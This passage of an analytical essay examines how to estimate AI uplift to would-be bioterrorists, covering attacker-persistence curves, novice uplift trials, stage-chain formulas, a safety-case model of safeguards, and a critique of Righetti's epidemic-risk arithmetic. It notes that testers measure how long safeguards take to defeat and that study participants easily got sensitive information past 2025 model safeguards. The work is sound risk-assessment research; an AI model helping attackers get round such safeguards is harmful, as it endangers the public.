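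Montague overstates his disagreement with Sandberg and Nelson. He says they find that weak actors pose most of the danger, but in their model this is true only for short chains. He also gives no measurements to support his multiplier, and his argument concerns new agents with global consequences. The epidemics Righetti considers kill at least 10,000 people and mostly involve known viruses, so even if Montague is right about the worst catastrophes, a lone attacker could still cause an epidemic.

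In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply the chain to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. They judge that it could make four of seven steps easier, though they call this judgement subjective, and they argue that this in effect shortens the chain. But making steps easier can help far less than removing them. In the example above, doubling a weak actor's chance at each of four steps from 10% to 20% multiplies the chance of overall success by 16, whereas removing the four steps would multiply it by 10,000. If the hardest step is not among the four, it still limits what a weak actor can do.

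### How long attackers persist

Time is a resource too, and most people who start something difficult give up. Righetti counts people as trying to make a weapon only if they put in about a month's work, so the intent rate has to use the same threshold. If an estimator counted everyone who began, and only a third of them lasted a month, applying Righetti's figures to the whole group would overstate the number of serious attempts threefold.

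Righetti also gives results from a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting.

| Time worked | Righetti's estimate of the share still working | 90% credible interval | Survey medians, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20% to 60% | 35% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7% to 40% | 15% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2% to 30% | 5% |
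| 24 months | 4% | 1% to 20% | 1% |

Righetti's estimate follows a simple rule:

**Share still working after *t* months = 1 ÷ tᵏ**

His best guess for *k* is 1, which means that each doubling of the time halves the share of people who remain. His 90% interval is 0.5 to 1.55, which means that between about 70% and 35% of those people remain after each doubling.

The survey respondents expected a smaller share of people to continue at each stage. Their median estimates were that 43% of those who reach three months would reach six, 33% of those at six months would reach twelve, and 20% of those at twelve would reach twenty-four. An appendix to Righetti's report gives higher medians from the same survey: 50% at three months for both groups, 20% for experts and 25% for forecasters at six, and 8% for both at twelve. In both versions, respondents expected few people to last a year.

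The evidence behind these curves is thin. Rose Hadshar, who did much of the analysis for Righetti, judged how long 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lasted. At least three (23%) lasted twelve months and at least one (8%) lasted twenty-four. Many ended in arrest, so some of the plotters would have carried on for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks are rarely recorded in such collections, which makes attackers look more persistent than they are. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

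How an estimator measures time also makes a large difference. Righetti cites a study of lone attackers by Smith and colleagues, in which 80% went more than a year between their first preparatory act and their arrest, ten times his own estimate of the share who persist for a year. The figures are compatible because perseverance should be measured in months of work, while police records mostly contain dates. Someone may buy a piece of equipment and then do nothing for eight months.

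All of this concerns individuals, whereas a salaried team's project can continue when a member leaves. A state programme's persistence depends on how long the government keeps paying. Righetti uses the same curve for experts and novices, though he acknowledges that experts may persist longer because they expect to succeed. He ends the curve at two years because by then a science graduate could be well on the way to a doctorate and would no longer belong in the same class.

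### What saved time is worth

If an attack takes a year, only people who persist for a year can complete it. On Righetti's curve, 8 of every 100 people who work for a month last that long. If AI cuts the time needed to three months, 32 of them last long enough, four times as many. Using the survey medians, the number rises sevenfold, from 5 to 35. If the attack would otherwise take twenty-four months, cutting it to three raises the number eightfold on Righetti's curve (from 4 to 32) and 35-fold on the survey's (from 1 to 35).

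The general rule for Righetti's curve is:

**Rise in the share who last long enough = (old time ÷ new time)ᵏ**

The sooner attackers tend to give up, the larger *k* is and the more a given saving of time multiplies the number who finish. Cutting a year's work to three months would add nobody if everyone were willing to work for ten years, but if almost everyone quits within six months, it lets people finish who otherwise never would have. Someone reassured by how quickly would-be attackers give up should therefore worry more about a system that saves them time.

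The next table shows how much the answer depends on the curve. It treats the survey's percentages, like Righetti's, as shares of the people who work for at least a month.

| Curve | Of 100 people, last 3 months | Last 12 months | Last 24 months | Rise if 12 months become 3 | Rise if 24 months become 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline (*k* = 0.5) | 58 | 29 | 20 | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| Righetti's estimate | 32 | 8 | 4 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
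| Survey medians | 35 | 5 | 1 | 7-fold | 35-fold |
| Fast decline (*k* = 1.55) | 18 | 2 | 0.7 | 9-fold | 25-fold |

Given Righetti's interval for *k*, the fourfold rise could therefore be anywhere from twofold to ninefold. Combining opposite ends of his intervals for three and twelve months would give the wrong range, from a 30-fold rise (2% to 60%) to a fall (30% to 20%). A fall is impossible because anyone who works for twelve months has first worked for three.

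Averaging over the uncertainty in *k* lowers the estimated rise in how many people persist long enough. An estimator who gives equal weight to *k* = 0.5, 1 and 1.55 expects about 13 of 100 people to last twelve months and 36 to last three, a 2.8-fold rise, compared with fourfold under the central curve alone. The average is lower because most of the people expected to last a year come from the slow-decline case, where saving time increases the number by the smallest factor.

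The large multiples come partly from small starting numbers, so reporting them alone makes the disagreement look much larger than it is. In the invented country, two people a year work on an attack for at least a month, and a serious attempt kills 1,000 people on average. If the work takes twenty-four months, there are 80 expected deaths a year on Righetti's curve and 20 on the survey's. If it takes three months, there are 640 and 700. Expected deaths rise eightfold on Righetti's curve and 35-fold on the survey's, but the increases are 560 and 680 deaths, close enough that a developer would probably make the same decision with either curve.

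The effect of saving time also depends on which months are saved. Cutting the time from 24 months to 12 adds only 4 people in 100 on Righetti's curve, while cutting it from 12 to 3 adds 24. By his calculation from the survey medians, people who work for at least a year account for 63% of the successes expected from novices without AI, and those who work for at least six months account for 85%. He concludes that AI would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months if it is to raise novices' success rate substantially. A system that saves a committed attacker a few weeks does not meet that requirement.

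These calculations assume that anyone who stops too early has no chance of success. Righetti gives an example in which shorter attempts can succeed. Ten people work for a month, and 2 of them continue for a total of three months. The chance of success is 10% after one month and 50% after three, so the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets people do three months of work in one, all 10 have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5, or 2.8 times as many. If the 8 who stopped early had no chance without AI, the expected number would rise fivefold, from 1 to 5. Assuming that short attempts always fail therefore exaggerates the benefit of speed when some of them would succeed.

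AI might also change how long people persevere. People often quit because they are stuck, and a system that gets them past an obstacle may keep them going. Righetti mentions that AI could increase motivation but leaves this out of his model. If encouragement from AI lowered *k* from 1 to 0.5, the share who last twelve months would rise from 8% to 29%, almost the same increase as if the work took only three months.

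## Uplift: turning test results into a change in the chance of success

An attacker with a motive, money and time can still fail, and nobody can directly measure how much AI raises the chance of success. Having volunteers make the components of a biological weapon would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers therefore test people on safer tasks, and estimators have to work out what the results imply for a real attempt.

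### Knowledge tests and planning trials

Knowledge tests are the cheapest to run but give the least direct evidence of real-world success. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about what to do when experiments go wrong. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models reached 55% to 61% on their own. The novices' higher score doesn't mean they could outperform virologists in a laboratory, because the test covers only knowing what to do, and the experts can also do it.

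*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The study was small, with 57 participants, only ten of whom answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so an attacker who is good at using AI could gain more than these participants did.

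Even questions about practical work are usually less ambiguous than the work itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test in which AI has to interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It uses raw data because images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. A high score would be better evidence that a model can help when an experiment fails, but it would not show that a novice could carry out the advice.

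Planning trials come closer to measuring a change in the chance of success, because participants have to put the information together themselves. In Anthropic's two-day trial, which the consultancy Deloitte graded, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much as the control group (63% against 25%). Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic's threshold on this test was 2.8 times the control score. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3 even if the control score is exact.

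Whether a model can reach a threshold of this form also depends on how well the control group does. If the people with only the internet had scored above 36%, no model could have raised scores to 2.8 times theirs, because a perfect plan scores 100%.

A rubric score is also very different from a chance of success. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every participant made critical errors, although those with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. Suppose a plan made with the internet alone has six critical errors, a plan made with AI has three, and an attacker must find and correct every error to succeed. The next table shows how the uplift depends on the chance of correcting each error.

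| Chance of correcting each error | Success with the internet plan | Success with the AI plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The planning trial provides no evidence about which row is right. Ouagrham-Gormley, the political scientist who studied past weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that someone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. If so, the most realistic row for novices is the bottom one, where AI multiplies the chance of success many times but the chance remains very small.

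Hindustan Times reports that people with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols with newer models, Anthropic's Mythos and Opus, than with the internet alone. But every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas.

Two early studies that found no uplift are now mainly of historical interest. One was a planning experiment from 2023, when models were much weaker. The other was a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 with only eight people, all of whom did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks.

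### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Only a laboratory trial can test whether people can do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus, using a harmless virus.

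Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and in a companion survey experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The survey's predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's confidence interval, but its predicted baseline was nearly twice the real one. Risk estimates that take their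 baseline from a survey of experts could have a similar error.

AI looked more useful on the separate tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

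A real attempt would differ from the trial in ways that could raise or lower the uplift. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and kept the tasks separate, so participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Participants may also have used AI badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the others, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

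In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial participants' conversations with AI and found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Better advice should help novices, but it is not evidence that they would now succeed. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models yet. Hindustan Times reports that Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026.

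### Ratios and percentage points

Someone estimating risk has to apply a trial's result to people whose chance of success differs from the participants', so it matters a great deal whether the result is a relative or an absolute increase. From a baseline of 1%, "a 10% increase" could mean a rise to 1.1% (a tenth more) or to 11% (ten percentage points more).

The table below applies three effects to three baselines. The first two effects are roughly the ratios from the laboratory and planning trials. The second is a ratio of scores, so applying it to a chance of success is only an illustration.

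| Effect of AI | From 0.1% | From 1% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14% | 1.4% | 28% |
| 2.53 times | 0.25% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Plus 10 percentage points | 10.1% | 11% | 30% |

The ten-point increase is by far the largest effect at low baselines, but above a baseline of about 6.5% the 2.53-fold increase is larger. The invented country has one serious attempt a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The first effect adds 400 expected deaths a year, the 2.53-fold increase adds 1,530 and the ten-point increase adds 100,000.

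In the laboratory trial, AI raised the success rate at growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8%. An estimator could describe this increase in at least four ways, including all of the forms above, and then apply any of them to attackers with a 1% chance of success.

| Description of the result | New chance, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| Success rose 1.25-fold | 1.25% |
| The odds (success divided by failure) rose 1.8-fold | 1.8% |
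| Success rose by 13.5 percentage points | 14.5% |
| Failures fell by 30% | 31% |

All four descriptions fit the trial equally well, yet the last gives a chance of success 25 times that of the first. To choose among them, the estimator has to consider why people fail. If most failures come from mistakes that good advice would prevent, a large fall in failures is plausible even when the baseline chance of success is low. If most attackers fail because they can't get a laboratory or materials, advice will help few of them and the ratio is a better guide. A trial that provides both can't show which of these is true. For attackers whose chance of success is close to zero, using the bottom two rows requires a specific argument that AI removes the main obstacle.

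It can also be unclear whether a published ratio compares odds or probabilities. The overall figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues may be a ratio of odds, because the largest rise they report on any one set of problems was about fourfold. If it is, someone who starts with a 25% chance of success would rise to 58%, only 2.3 times as high. Multiplying 25% by 4.16 would give an impossible 104%.

### A chain of stages

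The stages of a real attempt, such as planning, obtaining what the plan requires, practical work and release, are not equally hard, so the general form of the chain multiplies a separate chance for each. Anterola and colleagues use it for cyberattacks, but the formula is the same for biology:

**Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Each *p* is the chance of passing one stage for someone who has passed all the earlier ones. AI help can at most raise a stage's *p* to 1, which multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*, using the original *p*. This would double the overall chance if half of the people who reach the stage would have passed it without AI, and raise it 20-fold if only one in twenty would have.

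This makes it possible to test the common claim that help with information matters little as long as the practical stages stay hard. The next table divides an attack into one information stage and one practical stage, and assumes that AI makes the information stage certain to succeed but doesn't help with the practical stage.

| Information stage without AI | Practical stage | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Points added |
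|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 1% | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 20 | 47.5 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |

The difficulty of the practical stage doesn't affect the ratio, which depends only on how hard the information stage was. It does limit the percentage points added, because overall success can't exceed the chance of passing the practical stage. The claim is therefore right if information was already easy to get, but wrong in the last row. There, 99% of attackers fail the practical stage, yet perfect information raises expected deaths from 500 to 10,000 a year, assuming one attempt a year and a million deaths per success.

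Researchers can easily misjudge which stage people fail at. One task in the laboratory trial required participants to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, and then carry out the work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, so nearly all of their failures appeared to be practical. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt.

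| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Made the right choices | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Then succeeded by hand | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Most that perfect advice on the choices could multiply success by | 1.07 | 2.07 |

Perfect advice would have produced about one more success by the original count, but by the recount it could have produced at most about 13 more, for a total of 25. The total could be lower because the 31 people who chose wrongly may also have been clumsier. If their chance of succeeding by hand was half that of the others, the total would be about 18. Any use of the formula needs the same caution, because people who pass one stage only with AI's help will often do worse at the next than those who passed without it.

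Practical work may also be less of an obstacle than many people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices with only the internet grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one participant in seventeen completed the core sequence, even with the laboratory and materials provided. Beginners can evidently learn foundational skills in weeks, but most still find it hard to complete a whole sequence of them.

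When AI helps at several stages, the ratios multiply. Applying the trial's ratio of 1.42 once to the whole attack gives 1.42, but applying it to each of three stages gives 2.9, and to each of five gives 5.8. The trial also measured completion of all three core tasks and found a ratio of 0.79, with a confidence interval that ends just below 2.9. Anyone who multiplies a per-task ratio across stages should therefore explain why they expect a larger combined gain than the trial found.

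### Success as a function of time

The chain formula leaves out how long an attacker works, although people who persist for a year have a better chance than people who stop after a month. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build an uplift model around time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their model needs a curve *p*(*t*), which is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and a distribution *f*(*t*), which describes how common each length of effort is among attackers. Then:

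**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The integral averages the chance of success across attackers by multiplying the chance for each length of time by the share of attackers who work that long, then adding up the results. The estimator calculates it once with the curve for a world without the AI system and once with the curve for a world with it. Clymer and colleagues call the difference in expected harm the uplift. Their equation for the world without AI uses the curve for an AI system without safeguards, apparently by mistake, since the surrounding definitions require the no-AI curve.

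In the model, safeguards slow attackers down. Time spent trying to get past them produces no progress, so an attacker who works for six months achieves only what he could have achieved in less time with an unprotected system. The developer estimates the delay by paying testers to try to defeat the safeguards and recording how long they take.

The table below works through an example. The numbers of people follow Righetti's estimates of perseverance, and the chances of success are invented.

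| Time worked | People out of 100 | Chance without AI | Chance with AI, no safeguards | Chance with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 68 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16 | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 to 24 months | 4 | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 24 months or more | 4 | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| **Average** | | **0.68%** | **1.56%** | **0.97%** |

Without safeguards, AI adds 0.88 percentage points to the average chance of success. With them it adds 0.29, so the safeguards remove two-thirds of the uplift without blocking anyone completely. They would remove much less if they were easy to get past. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite the safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards added little time to those tasks.

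Even a small change in the first row would matter, because the row contains two-thirds of the people. If AI gave them a 1% chance of success, the average would rise by another 0.68 percentage points, almost as much as AI adds in all the other rows together. Estimators should therefore take particular care over the chances of people who give up early.

The trials covered only short periods of work. Participants in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work, and Anthropic's planning trial lasted two days. The effect of AI on someone who works for a year could be larger or smaller. In the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. If those without it would have caught up later, the trial overstates the benefit to patient attackers. But the AI group also got further on tasks they didn't finish,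 and the benefit could be larger than the trial shows if more of them would have completed those tasks with another few months.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of the six assumptions they list are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. One assumption is that attackers using a protected system make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Another is that these attackers gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day. A third is that only people who work for more than two weeks can succeed. The count of attempts must use the same cutoff, so a count based on Righetti's one-month minimum would be too low for this model.

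The most troublesome assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, because AI may also increase that number. In the invented country, AI added 8,000 expected deaths a year by tripling both the chance of success and the number of serious attempts, which rose from one a year to three. If a cautious developer put three attempts into the model, it would use that number both with and without AI, giving 3,000 deaths without AI and an increase of only 6,000. To avoid this, the developer should estimate the number of attempts separately for each case.

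Modelling time also makes it possible to estimate how quickly risk would rise if safeguards suddenly failed. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure with example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed their limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be fast enough in that case, but would be too late if AI shortened the attackers' work to a few days.

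## A worked estimate: lone attackers and an epidemic

Righetti's model combines means, ability and motive in one estimate. It covers lone attackers, meaning one to five people not acting for an organisation or a state, who make a known virus and release it to start an epidemic. He divides them into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and everyone else. For each group he multiplies:

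**Chance of an epidemic per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × intent rate × chance of escalation**

He then adds up the three groups and multiplies by the deaths an epidemic would cause, which gives expected deaths a year.

### The inputs

These are the central values from his summary. An arrow shows how a value changes in a hypothetical case where AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning.

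| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of escalation to an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

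The number of people with the means is among the best-supported inputs to the estimate. About 2,600 Americans earn a relevant doctorate each year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates, with a discount for older ones whose skills may be out of date. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford an attempt and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the whole world. The result is about 87,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

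Laboratory success is the chance of making the virus with the right equipment and no police interference, and it already accounts for people who give up early. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed the experts and forecasters whose views on perseverance also went into the model. The median answers imply a success rate of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. Twelve experts in an earlier assessment gave skilled people a higher chance, 55% to 75%, and novices 0% to 5%. Righetti chose 20% for PhDs (90% credible interval 5% to 50%) and 1% for graduates (0.1% to 4%).

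Righetti had no laboratory trial to draw on. In the later trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of novices with only the internet completed the core tasks. That is well above Righetti's 1%, but the tasks were separate parts of the work, and his figure includes people who would give up after a month.

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work: getting materials, setting up a place to work, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. One database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. Righetti adjusts such success rates upwards because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter.

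Righetti sets the intent rate ten times higher for PhDs than for graduates, because PhDs are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. The rate counts only people who put in at least a month's work.

For escalation, he estimates a 40% chance that at least one known virus is suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely enough to kill more than 10,000 people. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Whether a suitable virus exists is the same for every attacker. If none does, the chance of an epidemic by this route is close to zero however many people try, and if one does, the chance is two and a half times the average.

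The death toll is based on natural epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares have averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the averages depend heavily on a few enormous epidemics. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers them to 0.4–1.1 million.

### The hypothetical AI

The AI case is a threshold with two conditions that a future system might meet, not a finding about any existing model. In a randomised trial, AI would have to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a moderately difficult virus within three months. In a second trial, attack plans that graduates wrote with AI in two weeks would have to score an average of 7 out of 9 from judges appointed by the US national security community. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

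Hong and colleagues' trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models met the laboratory condition.

Righetti adds the ten points to the graduates' laboratory success rate, raising it from 1% to 11%. He also doubles the PhDs' rate, reasoning that a system able to teach graduates would probably help experts too. He raises the rate for others tenfold, but gives no reason for this in the note explaining his changes.

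The planning condition changes none of the numbers, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning is roughly offset by the tendency of people who master the laboratory work only with AI's help to be less capable at other tasks. The whole increase in risk therefore comes from laboratory success and the intent rate. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that we cannot tell from the model how much of the risk comes from coaching in planning.

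### The results

To get his results, Righetti drew each input at random from its range of plausible values, multiplied, and repeated this 100,000 times.

| Median result (90% credible interval) | Without AI | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
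| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups with low intent rates. The abstract for Righetti's report on GovAI's website instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

Righetti also considers a case in which AI or another tool also identifies more dangerous viruses. He raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the death toll to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000), mostly because he assumes deadlier epidemics.

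### Checking the arithmetic

Anyone can redo the main calculation from the table of inputs. For PhDs without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people able to carry out an attack. At an intent rate of 0.3 per million, they would carry out 0.006 attacks a year. A fifth of these would become epidemics, so the annual chance of an epidemic from this group is 0.12%. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.17%. The same steps give 1.4% for the AI case.

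This treats the operational figure as the share of attackers who get through, but Righetti's summary table labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The label must be wrong, because his main text defines the figure as the share who overcome these obstacles, and 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs he counts as able to do the laboratory work remain after this step. The overview in Appendix 2 repeats the wrong label, although the appendix's detailed discussion is about operational success.

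The main text also gives slightly different values, 65% for PhDs and 26% for everyone else. The next table shows how much these differences matter.

| Operational figures | Without AI | AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary values, as the share who get through | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Main text values, as the share who get through | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Summary values, as the share stopped | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| Righetti's published medians | 0.15% | about 1.0% |

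Taking the label literally hardly affects the result without AI, because the lower risk from PhDs happens to offset the higher risk from the other groups. It adds one percentage point to the result with AI. The main text's values come closest to the published results.

Even with the right inputs, multiplying central values may not give the same median as a simulation. Suppose the risk from each of two groups is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10, so adding the medians gives 20. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 100, so the median of the total is 101. When the uncertainty in each group's risk is lopsided in this way, the median of the total tends to be higher than the sum of the separate medians.

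Mixing means with medians also causes a mismatch. In the example, each group has a mean of 37 but a median of 10. Righetti's 2.5 million deaths appears to be a mean. He gives an interval of 0.1 million to 10 million and a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the median would be about 1 million. This mismatch is why multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice his published 2,000.

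The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians, but expected harm is a mean, which is higher here because some simulated results are far above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply means of about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without AI and 60,000 to 80,000 in the AI case. A developer weighing the cost of safeguards against expected deaths should use the means, which make the case for safeguards several times stronger than the medians do.

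### Where the increase comes from

The total does not show the change in who poses the risk. The next table uses the summary values and takes the operational figure as the share of attackers who succeed.

| Group | Chance per year without AI | Share of risk | Chance per year in the AI case | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 70% | 0.24% | 18% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 23% | 0.87% | 63% |
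| Others | 0.01% | 8% | 0.26% | 19% |
| **Total** | **0.17%** | | **1.38%** | |

Without AI, biology PhDs account for most of the risk, even though graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the AI case, more than four-fifths of the risk comes from people without a biology PhD. With the main text's operational figures, the PhDs' share falls from about three-quarters to a fifth.

Better laboratory skills are only part of the reason. The AI case also doubles the intent rate for graduates and others. The effects of the two changes, separately and together, are:

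| | Intent rates unchanged | Intent rates of non-PhDs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory success unchanged** | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| **Laboratory success raised** | 0.81% | 1.38% |

If the intent rates did not double, the chance of an epidemic would rise by 0.64 percentage points instead of 1.20, so nearly half of the increase depends on the doubling. Without better laboratory skills, the doubling would add only 0.05 points. It adds more when skills improve because it then applies to far more capable people. Righetti finds the same pattern when he varies the inputs for graduates. Raising their laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their intent rate to 1 per million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both takes them above 100,000.

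He doubles the intent rate because more people might be willing to try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. His argument for an increase is convincing, but the factor of two is a guess. It is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.3 in the formula that links the intent rate to the perceived chance of success.

The guess does not seem excessive given Righetti's other inputs. He assumes that PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed and 10 times as likely to try, and that graduates are 10 times as likely as others to succeed and 3 times as likely to try. If the chance of success fully explained the differences in how likely people are to try, the exponent would be between about 0.5 and 0.8. Some of the difference presumably comes from familiarity with the subject, so a lower exponent is reasonable. Applied to all three groups, an exponent of 0.5 would give 2.2% for the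 AI case, and an exponent of 1 would give 6.6%. Because the choice of exponent matters so much, the result without any change in intent, 0.8%, belongs beside the headline figure.

The ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success is probably too generous. The trial would measure success over three months, but on Righetti's perseverance curve only 32% of people who work for one month continue for three. If AI added ten points for those people and nothing for the rest, the average would rise by about three points, to 4%. The AI case would then fall from 1.4% to 0.8%, even with the doubled intent rates. The effect could be larger, since AI might also help people finish sooner or encourage them to continue.

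### The weakest input

The intent rate is more doubtful than the doubling. If it applies to everyone with the means, the model implies about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI: 0.045 by PhDs, 0.6 by graduates and 2 by others. Rose Hadshar's review of past cases for Righetti suggests that between 1970 and 2024 there were only about 2.5 cases in which the plotters would plausibly have pursued an epidemic if they could. Many attempts may go unrecorded. Some experts thought the true number of Americans with plans involving one toxin was more than 30 times the public count. But multiplying Hadshar's cases by 30 still gives only 1.4 attempts a year.

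The rate of attempts may be too high because of an apparent error. Righetti judges that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as common as publicly known plots to assassinate a US president. In his main text, he gives the rate of those plots as about 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. In his appendix, he gives it as one per 400 million person-years, which is right, because 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is one per 430 million. The main text's figure is about 35 times too high.

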